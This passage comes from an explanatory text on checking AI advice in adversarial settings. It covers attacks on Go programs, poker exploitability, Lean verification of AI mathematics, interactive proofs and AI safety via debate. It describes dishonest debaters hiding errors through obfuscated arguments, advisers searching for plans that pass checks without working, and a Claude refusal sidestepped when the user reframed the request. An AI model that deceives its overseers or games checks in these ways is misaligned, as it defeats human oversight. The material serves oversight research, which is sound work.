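| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then repairing the program | 42% |
| Replacing the type of neural network with a transformer | 78% |

In each case, the defending program examined up to 65,536 positions per move. The first two repairs worked well against the attackers used to design them. After the nine rounds, the program beat the attackers from earlier rounds almost every time, but it didn't learn a general defence. Most of the new attackers used variations of the same ring, which a human beginner can easily learn to avoid.

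The repairs did increase the computation needed for attacks. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. They also found that developing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so a defender that has to find the attacks itself may need far more computation.

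Go is a zero-sum game, so a maximin strategy exists that no opponent can beat on average. KataGo's training doesn't find this strategy. Wang and colleagues note that no one can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly, because the game has about $10^{172}$ positions. Training an attacker can show that a program is exploitable, but if the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed.

### A poker strategy with a known worst case

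In some games, researchers can check every possible opponent at once. Michael Bowling and colleagues did this in 2015 for heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. The game has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, few enough for computers to work through all of them.

Their program improved its strategy by playing against itself and recording regret, which measures how much better each option would have done than the one chosen. Suppose the defender in the game with two sites guards the warehouse while the attacker strikes the terminal. The defender loses 3 but would have lost nothing by guarding the terminal, so its regret for that option rises by 3. In later rounds, the defender chooses each option with a probability proportional to that option's total regret, counting negative totals as zero. The poker program kept such totals for every decision.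 Over many rounds, the average strategy approaches a maximin strategy. The calculation used 4,800 processor cores for 68 days.

The researchers then fixed the strategy and computed the best possible reply to it. This is much easier than solving the game, because the program's choices now have known probabilities, like the deal of the cards. A computer can work backwards from the end of each hand to find the opponent's best action at every point.

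The best reply wins less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of a single hand by about five big blinds, so over 61 million hands it changes the average by about $5/\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.0006 of a big blind. Even after a lifetime of play, a perfect opponent could not be 95% sure that its winnings weren't luck.

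This guarantee covers every betting strategy, including ones no one has invented, and doesn't depend on how the program did against past opponents. But it doesn't extend to the version of poker in which players may bet any amount. Viliam Lisý and Bowling showed in 2017 that some leading programs for that version did well against ordinary opponents but could lose more per hand than a player who folds every time.

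### Deciding how far to rely on an answer

Suppose the port authority has tested a scheduling program on 300 typical days without a failure. If the program failed on 1% of such days, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The authority can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, as long as future days resemble those in the test. It should check whether the new instances are larger or more crowded, since a program's performance can fall from excellent to mediocre when the number of cities grows from 15,000 to 45,000.

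The authority also needs to know who can influence the instances. A smuggler, unlike the weather or a breakdown, might search for instances on which the program fails. If the program fails on 1% of days and the smuggler can run a copy, testing it on 300 random days gives a 95% chance of finding a failure. If it fails on one day in 10,000, the smuggler needs about 30,000 tries for the same chance, which may take an afternoon. The smuggler can then try to recreate the conditions that caused the failure, for example by booking containers under false names. The authority can hire its own attackers to look for weaknesses first, but the experience with Go suggests that withstanding their attacks is only limited evidence of safety.

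A proven bound makes it matter much less who chose the instance. If a solver returns a plan that costs £1.02 million and proves that no plan can cost less than £1 million, the plan costs at most 2% more than the cheapest possible one, even if a rival designed the problem. The rival may be able to widen the gap or slow the search, but the authority will see this and can switch to a fallback. For a patrol strategy, the useful bound is on its exploitability. If the program can't give either kind of bound, the authority should use it only where mistakes do little harm or where no opponent can shape the problem.

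## Checking advice that one could not have computed

A port authority may not know how good its AI adviser is, or whether someone has tampered with it. The authority can still use the adviser's answer if checking it takes far less work than finding it did. To confirm that a plan is the best possible, the authority usually needs two certificates, one showing that the plan achieves a certain result and another showing that no plan can do better.

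The game with the terminal and the warehouse is small enough to show both. Suppose the adviser claims that the smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee is 3/4, and gives a strategy for each side:

| What the authority wants to confirm | Strategy the adviser supplies | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The loss need not exceed 3/4 | Defender guards the terminal with probability 3/4 | Strike on the terminal: $3 \times 1/4 = 3/4$. Strike on the warehouse: $1 \times 3/4 = 3/4$ |
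| No plan can force it lower | Attacker strikes the terminal with probability 1/4 | Guard at the terminal: $1 \times 3/4 = 3/4$. Guard at the warehouse: $3 \times 1/4 = 3/4$ |

The checks take four multiplications, however the adviser found the strategies. For a table with 1,000 options on each side, they take about two million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. If the adviser had recommended guarding the terminal with probability 0.7, the authority would have found that a strike there causes an average loss of 0.9, and that a better plan might reduce that loss by up to 0.15.

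### How checking makes an unreliable adviser useful

Suppose an adviser proposes a correct plan only 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. An authority that can check plans perfectly has a 90% chance of getting a correct one within 22 attempts, and a 99% chance within 44. If it could not check them, it would have no good way to choose among the 44 plans.

An imperfect check is much less helpful when the adviser is bad. Suppose a check accepts every correct plan and 1% of the wrong ones. If one in ten of the adviser's plans is correct, about 92% of the plans the check accepts are correct. If only one in 1,000 is correct, the check accepts about ten wrong plans for every correct one. The results could be even worse if the adviser searches for plans that pass the check, whether or not they work.

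Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved mathematical problems chosen so that a program can check any solution. Researchers can therefore test AI systems on them without reading a proof each time.

### Lean as a filter on AI mathematics

Most mathematical results need a proof, and someone or something has to check it. OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Because each result takes so little computation, a company can produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

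Lean can separate many valid proofs from invalid ones, because its kernel, the program that checks each step, applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it. Mathematicians have started to rely on this check. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result about fluid equations because its Lean verification had not finished.

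Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the results in the October release, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal proof at the step with the wrong sign. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

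A result can be trustworthy without a Lean proof. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that some facts are obvious to a specialist but laborious to formalise. For example, a specialist can easily see that a program stays efficient if it runs an efficient test several times and combines the answers, but in Lean someone has to prove this for a precise model of a computer. An argument that depends on $n^2$ being less than $2^n$ also fails when $n$ is 2, 3 or 4, so a formal proof has to treat those inputs separately.

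### What a person still has to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what people think. Suppose an AI model has to prove that a patrol plan stays within budget, and it writes this as "the budget minus the cost is at least zero". If both amounts are natural numbers, Lean's subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is then true of every plan, however expensive. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, but the authority still wouldn't know whether the plan stays within budget.

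*AIProver* (2026), a system for translating research mathematics into Lean, has a procedure for finding such mistakes. Under its instructions, the model must find the part of the formal statement that expresses each clause of the original theorem, then look for anything in the formal statement that the original doesn't contain. An added assumption can make a theorem much easier to prove, and replacing "every number" with a fixed number reduces the theorem to a single case.

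Checking a statement can take far less work than checking its proof. One paper in the October release takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. A theorem about less familiar objects may need many new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

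The reader also has to compare the formal theorem with the announcement. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere has the same smooth structure as the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

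Some further checks are routine. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria, which include a trusted version of the statement, a build without errors and a second, independent kernel. Others need knowledge of the field, since Lean can't check, for example, whether a theorem has been proved before. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines an earlier release of ten results, all of which had Lean proofs, and argues that people must still check the assumptions of any theorems the proof borrows and the claims about the result's place in history.

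### Claims without a short certificate

Even a correct formal proof can be too long for anyone to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways of colouring the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. They found a colouring that works up to 7,824. It takes up less than a kilobyte, and a laptop can check every triple almost instantly.

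They also proved that no colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825. There are $2^{7825}$ colourings to rule out, and the proof their SAT solver produced takes up about 200 terabytes. Another program checked the proof, but that took thousands of hours of processor time.

If NP differs from co-NP, some instances with no solution have no short proof of that fact. The colouring problem only illustrates this, because someone may still find a short proof that no colouring works for 7,825.

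Many particular claims that no solution exists have short certificates. If the adviser says that twelve patrol posts are too few, it may be able to list thirteen sites such that no post covers more than one of them. Each of those sites needs its own post, so twelve can't be enough. But this kind of certificate isn't always available. Suppose there are three sites and three possible posts, each covering a different pair of sites. One post is too few because none covers all three sites, but a list can't show this because every two sites share a post.

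Certifying that a move wins a long game is harder, because the winning player needs an answer to every sequence of replies. If the opponent has ten reasonable replies at each of 20 turns, a complete plan has to cover $10^{20}$ lines of play. Sometimes a simple rule gives the right answer to every reply, but no one expects such a rule to exist for every position in games like Hex.

### Questioning a prover

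A user who can ask questions can check much more than one who only reads a proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier chooses some questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for all of them. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

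The sum-check protocol, from around 1990, shows how this works. Suppose the prover claims that the values of

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + x_1$$

add up to 3 when each variable can be 0 or 1. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the claim is true. The verifier can confirm this without adding them up:

1. The prover leaves $x_1$ open, writes it as $X$ and adds up the values for $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. This gives $X + 2X = 3X$. The verifier checks that $3X$ is 0 at $X=0$ and 3 at $X=1$, which add up to 3.
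2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for $x_1$. Since $3 \times 5 = 15$, the prover now has to show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 15$.
3. The prover leaves $x_2$ open and sends $g(5,X) = 5X + 5$. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 10, add up to 15.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives $5 \times 7 + 5 = 40$. The verifier works out $g(5,7) = 5 \times 7 + 5 = 40$ from the original definition. The final check is $40 = 40$, so the verifier accepts.

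A prover that claims the sum is 4 must send a different formula in the first step, such as $4X$. At 5 this gives 20 instead of 15, so the prover must then defend another false claim. It can send $10X + 5$ next, because $5 + 15 = 20$. But at 7 this gives 75, and the verifier's own calculation gives 40.

The verifier accepts only formulas of the form $aX + b$, and two different formulas of this form agree for at most one of the 101 possible numbers. A false claim therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of becoming a true one in each round, and less than a 2% chance over both rounds.

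The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's numbers. If the prover had known that the verifier would pick 5, it could have sent $59X + 23$ in the first step. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 105, which is 4 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 318, which is 15 modulo 101. The rest of the conversation would then go as it does for the true claim.

The protocol saves no work with two variables, but with 100 variables the sum has $2^{100}$ terms and the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of $g$. The verifier can use it to check that a 3-SAT instance has no solution. As in the example of the three boats, multiplying the conditions' scores for each combination and adding up the products gives the number of solutions, so the prover has to show that this sum is zero. For 100 choices and 427 conditions, with a prime just above $2^{100}$ in place of 101, the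 probability that the verifier will accept a false claim is at most about $10^{-27}$.

Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" answer through an interactive proof, and the result is

$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE}.$$

A sufficiently powerful prover could therefore convince a much weaker computer that a player can force a win in Hex on a large board, without listing every line of play. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved soon afterwards that a verifier can check every problem in NEXP if it has several provers that can't communicate with each other. *Computational Complexity* notes that this was strong evidence that extra provers help. NEXP includes the problem of the two patrol boats under radio silence.

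These theorems reduce the verifier's work but not the prover's. An adviser that can't count the solutions of an instance can't answer the verifier's questions about them. Later protocols cover calculations that the prover can finish in polynomial time, and let the verifier check them much faster than it could repeat them.

### Debate between two AI systems

The sum-check protocol needs an exact formula because, in the last step, the verifier calculates $g$ at 5 and 7, although the variables originally stood for yes-or-no choices. This is easy with a formula, but many strategic questions depend on human judgement. A harbour master can judge the risk if a ship sails or if it stays in port, but can't judge the risk when the variable for sailing equals 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that IP = PSPACE is false in general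 when the calculation can consult a source, such as a person, whose workings the verifier can't see.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to check such advice in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the end of the argument. Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £5 million and the other disagrees. The first debater splits the invoices in half and states a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these totals must also be wrong, and the second debater picks that half. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

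Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters are perfect. For Hex, the debaters can play out the game, and the judge only has to see who wins. The theorem still holds when the judge consults human judgement, which is why AI safety researchers became interested in debate.

Perfect debaters would need unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) adds that debate relies on two equally capable systems and on one of them telling the truth. Training both systems to win may make them truthful if lies are harder to defend than to refute, but Irving and colleagues recognised that this condition could fail in some settings.

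### Obfuscated arguments

In the invoice example, the honest debater can find the wrong half by adding it up. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described cases in which the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly determine that the number isn't prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater can only guess which. If it guesses wrong, it disputes a true claim and loses. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater must guess again.

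A judge who trusts the fast test could settle this dispute. An argument about a long military plan may have no such test, and the honest debater may have good reasons to doubt the conclusion but be unable to point to the error. The problem also appeared in Barnes's experiments.

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater has to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent then points to a faulty step. The dishonest debater in the example would have to rule out about $10^{300}$ possible factors in writing, so it could never finish its argument. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of steps that people judge stays constant however long the argument is. But the protocol works only when a complete argument is short enough for an AI system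 to write out, and writing one out may be impractical for a large software project.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shorter method of dividing a claim into parts (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it gets the direction right.

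In the example with the large number, the estimator can tell, without finding the factor, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so it can give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover can't find the factor either, it will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover then divides that claim's range into ten smaller ones, the next estimate is likely to be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from its misleading argument.

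An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims can rarely change the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to fail, because exactly one step, though not always the same one, could be wrong every time. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are this fragile because it can't distinguish them from misleading ones.

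The estimator may also need a lot of computation. The proved bound on its computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims at each stage. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

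Debate may be unnecessary when the answer doesn't depend on every human judgement being right. Chen and colleagues developed single-prover protocols based on spot checks for such cases. Suppose an assessment uses 1,000 judgements and would stay the same if up to 5% of them changed. A prover has to falsify more than 50 to change the result, and 60 random checks would then find at least one false judgement more than 95% of the time. The full protocols also confirm that the prover asked the right questions. No such protocol can work for every calculation, because if a single judgement can change the answer, the verifier may have to check them all.

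### Experiments with AI debaters

Experiments have tested simpler debates than the theorems cover. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read. Two language models argued for different answers and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

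The genuine quotations worked as small certificates, which probably made the judges' task easier. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate also helped weaker AI models judge stronger ones when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, logic and other tasks without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old. They give some support for using debate to pass on evidence, but they didn't test whether debate still works when a skilled debater hides an error in a long argument.

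### A correct proof about the wrong problem

Suppose the port authority has checked both certificates for the two-site game, but the warehouse now holds medicine and is worth 5 instead of 1. Under the recommended plan, an attacker who strikes the warehouse gains $5 \times 3/4 = 3.75$ on average. The best plan for the true values guards the terminal only 3/8 of the time and limits the average loss to 1.875. The certificates are still correct, but only for the old table. They also cannot show that the table omits a site, such as a fuel depot.

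Debate can help if one of the debaters knows about the medicine and can show the judge a delivery note. But if both debaters and the judge rely on the same outdated stock list, the debate will end with the wrong answer. The theorems about debate assume that the human answers are correct, so they do not apply when everyone shares the same mistake.

The goal can also be wrong, and the certificates can't show whether it is. The plan in the certificate minimises the average loss, but the authority may be unable to survive even one successful strike on the terminal. In that case it should guard the terminal all the time and accept a guaranteed loss of 1 at the warehouse, even though the average loss is higher.

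## Whether advice open to everyone can help defenders without helping attackers

If the port authority gets its patrol plan from a public chatbot, a smuggler can ask the chatbot for the same plan. The chatbot could refuse anyone who sounds like a smuggler, but smugglers can learn to sound like port officials. Mattsson and colleagues give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to expect, it listed tactics that a bully could use, such as correcting someone in public over small things.

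The researchers then told Claude that the user might be lying and asked for an answer that would help only a sincere user. Claude replied that this wasn't fully possible and suggested steps such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. These steps are probably more useful to a victim than to a bully, but the victim might have been better off also getting the list. Mattsson and colleagues use game theory to find out whether a cleverer AI could avoid this conflict.

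### A game with a public adviser

In the model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game once, and both know the payoff table. An AI with unlimited computing power publishes advice that both can read. Few real conflicts are zero-sum, but the assumption gives "helpful" and "harmful" exact meanings. Advice helps either player if it lets that player compute its own maximin strategy.

The paper describes the players' limits using the class DET, which contains the problems that reduce to computing the determinant of an integer matrix. One such problem is solving a system of linear equations that has exactly one solution. DET lies inside P, and polynomially many processors working in parallel can solve its problems in time that grows only like a power of $\log n$. Theorists conjecture that the hardest problems in P can't be sped up this way, which would make DET smaller than P, but no one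 has proved it. The attacker in the model can solve every problem in DET and every problem that the defender can solve, but nothing harder.

Mattsson and colleagues consider three conditions on the AI:

1. **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the advice lets the defender compute its maximin strategy.
2. **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker compute its maximin strategy.
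3. **No situational awareness.** The AI gives everyone the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it.

They prove that no AI can meet all three.

### From the defender's strategy to the attacker's

The proof depends on a lemma with two parts. First, finding the attacker's strategy from the payoff table alone is P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in P. A reduction turns any circuit of AND and OR gates into a table in which the defender can guarantee at least zero if and only if the circuit outputs "true". Second, anyone who knows the defender's strategy can find the attacker's by solving a system of linear equations.

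If the game with one guard, a terminal worth 3 and a warehouse worth 1 also has a shed worth 0.5, the AI advises the defender to guard the terminal with probability 3/4, the warehouse with probability 1/4 and the shed never. The attacker reads this advice and works out that it would gain 0.75 on average at either the terminal or the warehouse but only 0.5 at the shed, so it can ignore the shed.

The attacker's strategy must also make the two guard positions equally good for the defender, because otherwise the defender would always choose the better one. Let $q_T$ and $q_W$ be the probabilities of striking the terminal and the warehouse, and $L$ the defender's average loss. A guard at the terminal leaves the warehouse open, so $q_W = L$. A guard at the warehouse leaves the terminal open, so $3q_T = L$. The probabilities add up to 1. Together these conditions are

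$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\\3&0&-1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}q_T\\q_W\\L\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of this matrix is −4. Replacing its first column with the column on the right gives a determinant of −1, so $q_T = (-1)/(-4) = 1/4$. The same method, called Cramer's rule, gives $q_W = 3/4$ and $L = 3/4$. It shows why a class defined by determinants includes solving linear equations.

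The advice saves the attacker more work in a large game. Suppose each side has 1,000 options and the defender's strategy uses 12 of them. The attacker learns from the advice which 12 the defender uses, and can quickly calculate which 12 of its own options are the best replies. It then has 13 equations to solve.

This works only if the number of best replies equals the number of options the defender uses. Game theorists call a game generic if it has no coincidental ties that create extra best replies, and a tiny random change to any game's payoffs will almost certainly make it generic. The lemma also works with the roles reversed, so publishing the attacker's best strategy would let the defender compute its own.

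### Why the conditions conflict

Suppose the advice lets the defender compute its maximin strategy in every game. The attacker can read the same advice and do the same calculations, so it can also compute the defender's strategy. It can then solve the linear equations to find its own strategy. Since this works in every game, the second condition fails.

Any two of the conditions can hold together if the attacker can't find its strategy without help. The AI meets a different pair of them depending on whether it tells the strategy only to the defender, publishes it to everyone, or says nothing.

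The theorem is relevant to advice only if DET is smaller than P. If the two are equal, the theorem remains true, but the attacker could compute its strategy in every game without help, so the second condition would fail even if the AI gave no advice.

Whenever public advice gives the defender its exact strategy in a game, it also gives the attacker one. This holds for each game separately, so the AI cannot avoid the problem by being slightly less helpful. The first condition requires help in every game and the second requires only one game in which the attacker stays ignorant, but withholding advice about one game protects only that game.

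### The same conflict in an NP-hard game

The paper's second example relies on the gap between P and NP. It is the game in which a defender divides guards between two sites and an attacker strikes one of them with half the guards' total strength. Suppose the guards have strengths 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the attacker has strength 5. The defender's payoffs are:

| Strength sent to the left site | Attacker strikes left | Attacker strikes right |
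|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Less than 5 | −1 | 1 |

An equal split exists, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5. The defender should use this split two thirds of the time and send more than 5 to the left site the rest of the time, which guarantees an average of 1/3. The attacker should strike left with probability 2/3.

If the guard with strength 3 had strength 9 instead, the attacker would have strength 8 and no equal split would exist. The middle row would disappear, and the attacker should then strike each site half the time. To choose between the two strategies, the attacker has to know whether an equal split exists, and deciding that is NP-complete. But the defender's published plan would contain the split, and the attacker could check it by adding at most five numbers. The three conditions therefore conflict here too, as long as the plan is a lottery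 over a reasonably short list of rosters.

### Who loses when the attacker knows its strategy

The theorem defines harm by what the attacker can compute, which isn't the same as the damage it does. A maximin strategy keeps its guarantee even if the attacker knows it. The original game with two sites shows the difference. The table gives the defender's average loss:

| | Attacker always strikes the terminal | Attacker uses its maximin strategy |
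|---|---|---|
| Defender always guards the terminal | 0 | 0.75 |
| Defender splits its guard's time equally | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Defender uses its maximin strategy | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A defender that follows the advice loses 0.75 whether or not the attacker has read it. Only the defender in the top row is worse off when the attacker reads the advice. This defender always guards the terminal, and it lost nothing before because the attacker happened to always strike there. Once the attacker changes its strategy, the defender's loss rises to 0.75. In the middle row, the attacker gains more by keeping its old strategy than by using the one that the theorem counts as harmful.

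A defender that follows the advice can still lose the benefit of the attacker's mistakes. In the game with the shed, an uninformed attacker might strike the shed and gain only 0.5. With public advice, the attacker would learn that the terminal and the warehouse are better targets, so the defender's loss would rise to 0.75, but no higher.

Public advice therefore mainly harms defenders who don't receive it or don't act on it. Software updates regularly cause this harm. A patch gives every user a way to remove a flaw, but an attacker can compare the program before and after the patch to find where the flaw was. Users who haven't installed the patch are then in more danger than before. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours, while software companies take an average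 of about 63 days to fix a known flaw.

### Approximate advice and real users

The theorem covers only exact advice. Suppose the AI tells the defender to guard the terminal with probability 0.74 instead of 0.75. The defender loses very little, but the AI no longer meets the first condition. An attacker that takes the advice literally calculates gains of 0.78 at the terminal and 0.74 at the warehouse, so only the terminal is a best reply, and the equations for the attacker's own strategy have no solution. In a game this small, the attacker can guess that the two sites should be tied, but in a large one it might be much less clear which near-ties to treat as real. Mattsson and colleagues don't determine how much less helpful an AI would have to be to become harmless.

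The players also need the adviser less if approximate answers are good enough. The simple learning methods that shift probability towards successful options can get within a fixed error of the best guarantee, and many processors can share the work of each round. Both players could therefore come close to that guarantee without advice. The lemma's hardness result applies to exact strategies, and the tables in its proof are far more precise than real payoffs. A port authority may not know the value of its warehouse to even two decimal digits. To remove ties, the proof multiplies payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 by a very large power of two and adds a different small number to each. For a table with ten options on each side, some entries have more than 234,000 binary digits.

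Real attackers are also probably not limited to DET. An ordinary laptop can solve a zero-sum table with 1,000 options on each side, so a smuggler who has the table needs no adviser. Even the game with unequal guards is easy to solve at realistic precision. If 100 guards have whole-number strengths up to 1,000, a computer can find an equal split, or show that none exists, in about 5 million steps by recording which totals are reachable. The search would be hard only if the strengths had dozens of digits.

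The computational model fits better where a short description of the problem expands into an enormous payoff table, as in scheduling air marshals. But a real AI adviser is limited in such cases too. A chatbot's users usually lack the table itself, since they may not know which sites are vulnerable, what each is worth or what an attacker can do.

### When the AI knows something that the players don't

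Mattsson and colleagues study this kind of help in a second model. The AI knows a fact that affects both players' payoffs, while the players know only how likely each possibility is. Both players trust what the AI reveals.

In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both find it or both miss it, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the attacker still finds it half the time, so the defender gets an average of $(1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4$. If the AI tells both, they share the treasure and each gets 1/2, so public advice doesn't help the defender in this game, however much computing power anyone has.

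In other games, the AI can publish only the facts that help the defender. Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world. In A and B, the result depends only on the defender's choice between two options, and in C and D it depends only on the attacker's. The AI can reveal the state every time, or only when it is A or B:

| State | Whose choice matters | Defender's payoff if the AI always reveals the state | Defender's payoff if it reveals only A and B |
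|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defender's | 1 | 1 |
| B | Defender's | 1 | 1 |
| C | Attacker's | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | Attacker's | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the AI says nothing, the attacker can infer that the state is C or D, but it can't tell which, so it chooses correctly only half the time. The defender does as well as it would with full disclosure in A and B, and the attacker learns nothing it can use.

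This is the most hopeful result in the paper, and it resembles what Claude did when it suggested keeping notes instead of listing tactics. It requires facts that help only one side. Finding the best facts to publish can also be hard. Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi proved in 2020 that computing the best result a defender can get from public messages is NP-hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

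### Two games in which a well-meaning AI does harm

Extra private information never hurts the player who has it in a zero-sum game, but it can in other games, because the opponent may change its behaviour in response. Thomas Schelling drew attention to this in 1960, and Mattsson and colleagues give two examples with an AI whose goal is always the best outcome for the defender.

In the first, a fact is equally likely to be A or B. The defender can guess which or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses left or right. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's:

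| | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and chooses right, so the defender gets 3. Suppose instead that the AI can privately tell the defender the answer. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is worth 1 more to the defender than declining, so the AI gives the answer and the defender guesses. The attacker knows the AI exists and chooses left. The defender gets 2, even though the advice was true and the defender was correct to follow it.

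In the second game, the AI's messages are public and everyone can verify them. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which:

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender makes its strength public, because doing so prevents any attack and raises its payoff to 3. The attacker then infers that a silent defender is weak and makes a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to $(3 - 10)/2 = -3.5$.

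In both games, the AI could prevent the harm by committing in advance to say nothing. A promise isn't enough, because once the AI knows the fact, speaking looks better for the defender. The attacker would have to be sure that the AI couldn't or wouldn't speak. A company could try to assure the attacker of this with a blanket refusal policy, but outsiders would need a way to confirm that the policy had no exceptions.

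### Finding out who is asking

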